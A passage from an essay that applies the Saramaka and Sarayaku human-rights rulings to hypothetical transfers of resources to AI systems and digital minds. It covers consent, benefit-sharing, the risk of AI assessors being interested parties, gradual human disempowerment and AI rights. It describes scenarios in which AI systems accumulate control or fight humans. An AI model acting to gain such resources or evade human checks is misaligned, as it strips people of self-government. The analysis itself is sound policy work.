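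Benefit-sharing would do little to prevent such a transfer, though a fair share can make a bad project unprofitable when the project is an ordinary mine. Suppose humans would lose something they value at 100, and digital minds would gain 1,000,000. A share of one per cent would give humans 10,000, a hundred times their loss, and leave the digital minds with 990,000. Nobody in the digital minds' position would give up the transfer to avoid sharing that much.

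Humans would also have to collect their share. Suriname is a small state that other governments can embarrass, yet it has been slow to pay what the Court ordered. AI systems that controlled 99.99 per cent of all resources would be harder to sue, so a promise of future payments would be worth less than assets that humans kept from the start.

Consultation needs representatives. The Saramaka choose theirs by custom, but humanity has no custom for choosing its own. The United Nations represents states, and a state may be in conflict with people it represents, as Suriname was with the Saramaka. Requiring every person to agree would amount to a ban on taking the resources, while a majority could give away what the minority lives on, as reportedly happened in Peru's oil consultations. Under Saramaka law, no single clan may sell its land. This suggests that no single company or country could consent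 for humanity, but it doesn't settle who could.

The representatives would also need advice from someone with no stake in their answer. People who learned about the transfer mainly from the AI systems that would receive the resources would be in a similar position to villagers briefed only by the oil company, which the Court ruled out in *Sarayaku*.

Impact assessment has the same difficulty, but more severely. A state can find independent, capable experts to study creeks and bridges. For a transfer of this size, the only assessors able to predict the effects might be advanced AI systems, which might also be the beneficiaries. Using a second system would not help much if it were a copy of the first or had been trained on the same data.

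Humans could approve only what they can check. They might transfer a small part of the resources first, measure the results themselves, and keep the power to take it back. If super-beneficiaries exist, this delay would deprive them of a great deal of well-being. However, the precautionary approach that the Court took to the Tagaeri and Taromenane suggests that people who cannot judge a risk do not have to bear it just because nobody has proved the harm.

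The survival limit would protect humans the most. The Court meant the survival of a way of life, so a transfer that left humans well fed but unable to govern themselves would probably breach a limit of that kind. A limit that only required humans to stay alive would allow a transfer that left them 0.01 per cent of a much richer world, because they would easily survive on that.

The Saramaka have ties to a particular forest, and they own that forest rather than a fraction of Suriname's wealth. If humans ever bargained to keep a percentage of the resources wanted for AI, it would likewise matter more which things they kept than how much. They could keep all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and still have far less than 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output, because the planet receives less than a billionth of it. A different 0.01 per cent might consist of money and include no river or city that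 anyone cares about.

A single transfer of nearly everything would clearly be a large project with a major impact, so it would require consent. A government could avoid this requirement only by splitting the transfer into smaller ones or by failing to recognize that it was making such a transfer.

### Transfers too small to notice

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies, for instance, has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing control in one area speeds up its loss in others, since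 companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws. They warn that the loss could be permanent even if every AI system did what its operators wanted.

Each step in this process could look reasonable. A firm replaces its accountants, a ministry lets an AI system review licence applications, and a dry region gives another 200 megawatts to a data centre. Suppose each transfer takes one per cent of what humans still control, and the law requires consent only for transfers above five per cent, so none of them needs consent. After 69 transfers, humans have lost half of what they had, and after 917 they have less than 0.01 per cent left. They have then reached Shulman and Bostrom's division without anyone proposing it, and with no guarantee of the growth that was supposed to make it attractive.

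If the law added the transfers together and measured the total loss against what humans had at the start, the sixth transfer would cross the five per cent line and need consent. The Court already requires impact assessments to consider cumulative effects, but it has not clearly required the same for the consent threshold. This could matter in Ceará, where, according to Linhares, the complex at Caucaia may grow to one gigawatt, about two-thirds of what the whole state now uses. The first 200 megawatts are only about 13 per cent of the state's use.

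Deciding what to count is much harder when nobody hands over a forest or a power line. Most of the steps Kulveit and colleagues describe are ordinary private decisions that the people directly involved agree to. A state could track a few indicators, such as workers' share of national income or the share of public decisions that a human has really reviewed. It would then need a rule for what happens when an indicator falls too far, and the affected firms would object, often correctly, that none of them had done anything wrong.

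Whether a company or government needs people's cooperation may also matter more than any formal safeguard. According to the chief, the Anacé got a meeting because they could stop construction, and in Peru protest influenced oil companies more than consultation did. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil wealth, which lets a government neglect its people because it does not depend on their work. If this comparison holds, people should secure their rights while others still need their cooperation. If the law gave them a right to be consulted only after that, the right would depend on the goodwill of whoever had to consult them.

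Kulveit and colleagues may be too pessimistic. People could use AI to read a 900-page impact study in an evening or to find out that a ministry is splitting up a project, and communities without lawyers would gain the most. People might also stay rich if they kept their ownership of companies and land. But owners need courts and police to protect their property, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument is partly about whom those institutions would serve. The Saramaka have owned their land under international law since 2007 but have not been able to keep loggers out.

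### Could a ban wrong digital minds?

Even if all these safeguards are weak, Shulman and Bostrom's argument counts against governments replacing them with a ban on any transfer of resources to AI systems. If digital minds have moral status, a rule that they may never own anything could harm an enormous number of them, and future generations might regard it as one of the worst injustices in history. Similarly, the Court treated Suriname's failure to recognise the Saramaka as a legal person as a violation in itself. The comparison is limited, because the Saramaka clearly had interests, while the interests of digital minds are still conjectural.

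A ban might also be dangerous for humans. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems with goals of their own would have less reason to fight humans if they could own property and make contracts, because they could get what they wanted by trade. This resembles the case against banning all extraction on Saramaka land. However, Salib and Goldstein's argument assumes that trade would stay worthwhile for the AI systems after they became much stronger than their human partners.

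These arguments support letting digital minds own some things, but they do not show that humans must give up the resources they live on. A person can owe a stranger food and shelter without having to give him their home, and under the judgment's logic even a pressing public need must respect the survival limit. There may be enough for both humans and digital minds, since most of the Sun's energy reaches no planet and nobody depends on it.

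It also matters whether the digital minds already exist. A mind that is running and can suffer has a claim now, while one that a company might create next year has at most a much weaker claim. Many philosophers would say that not creating it wrongs nobody. In applying the Saramaka judgment's necessity test, a government could refuse to count any need that a developer produced by creating the minds that have it. Without such a rule, a company could run a billion copies of a digital mind and then cite their welfare as the reason for taking a forest.
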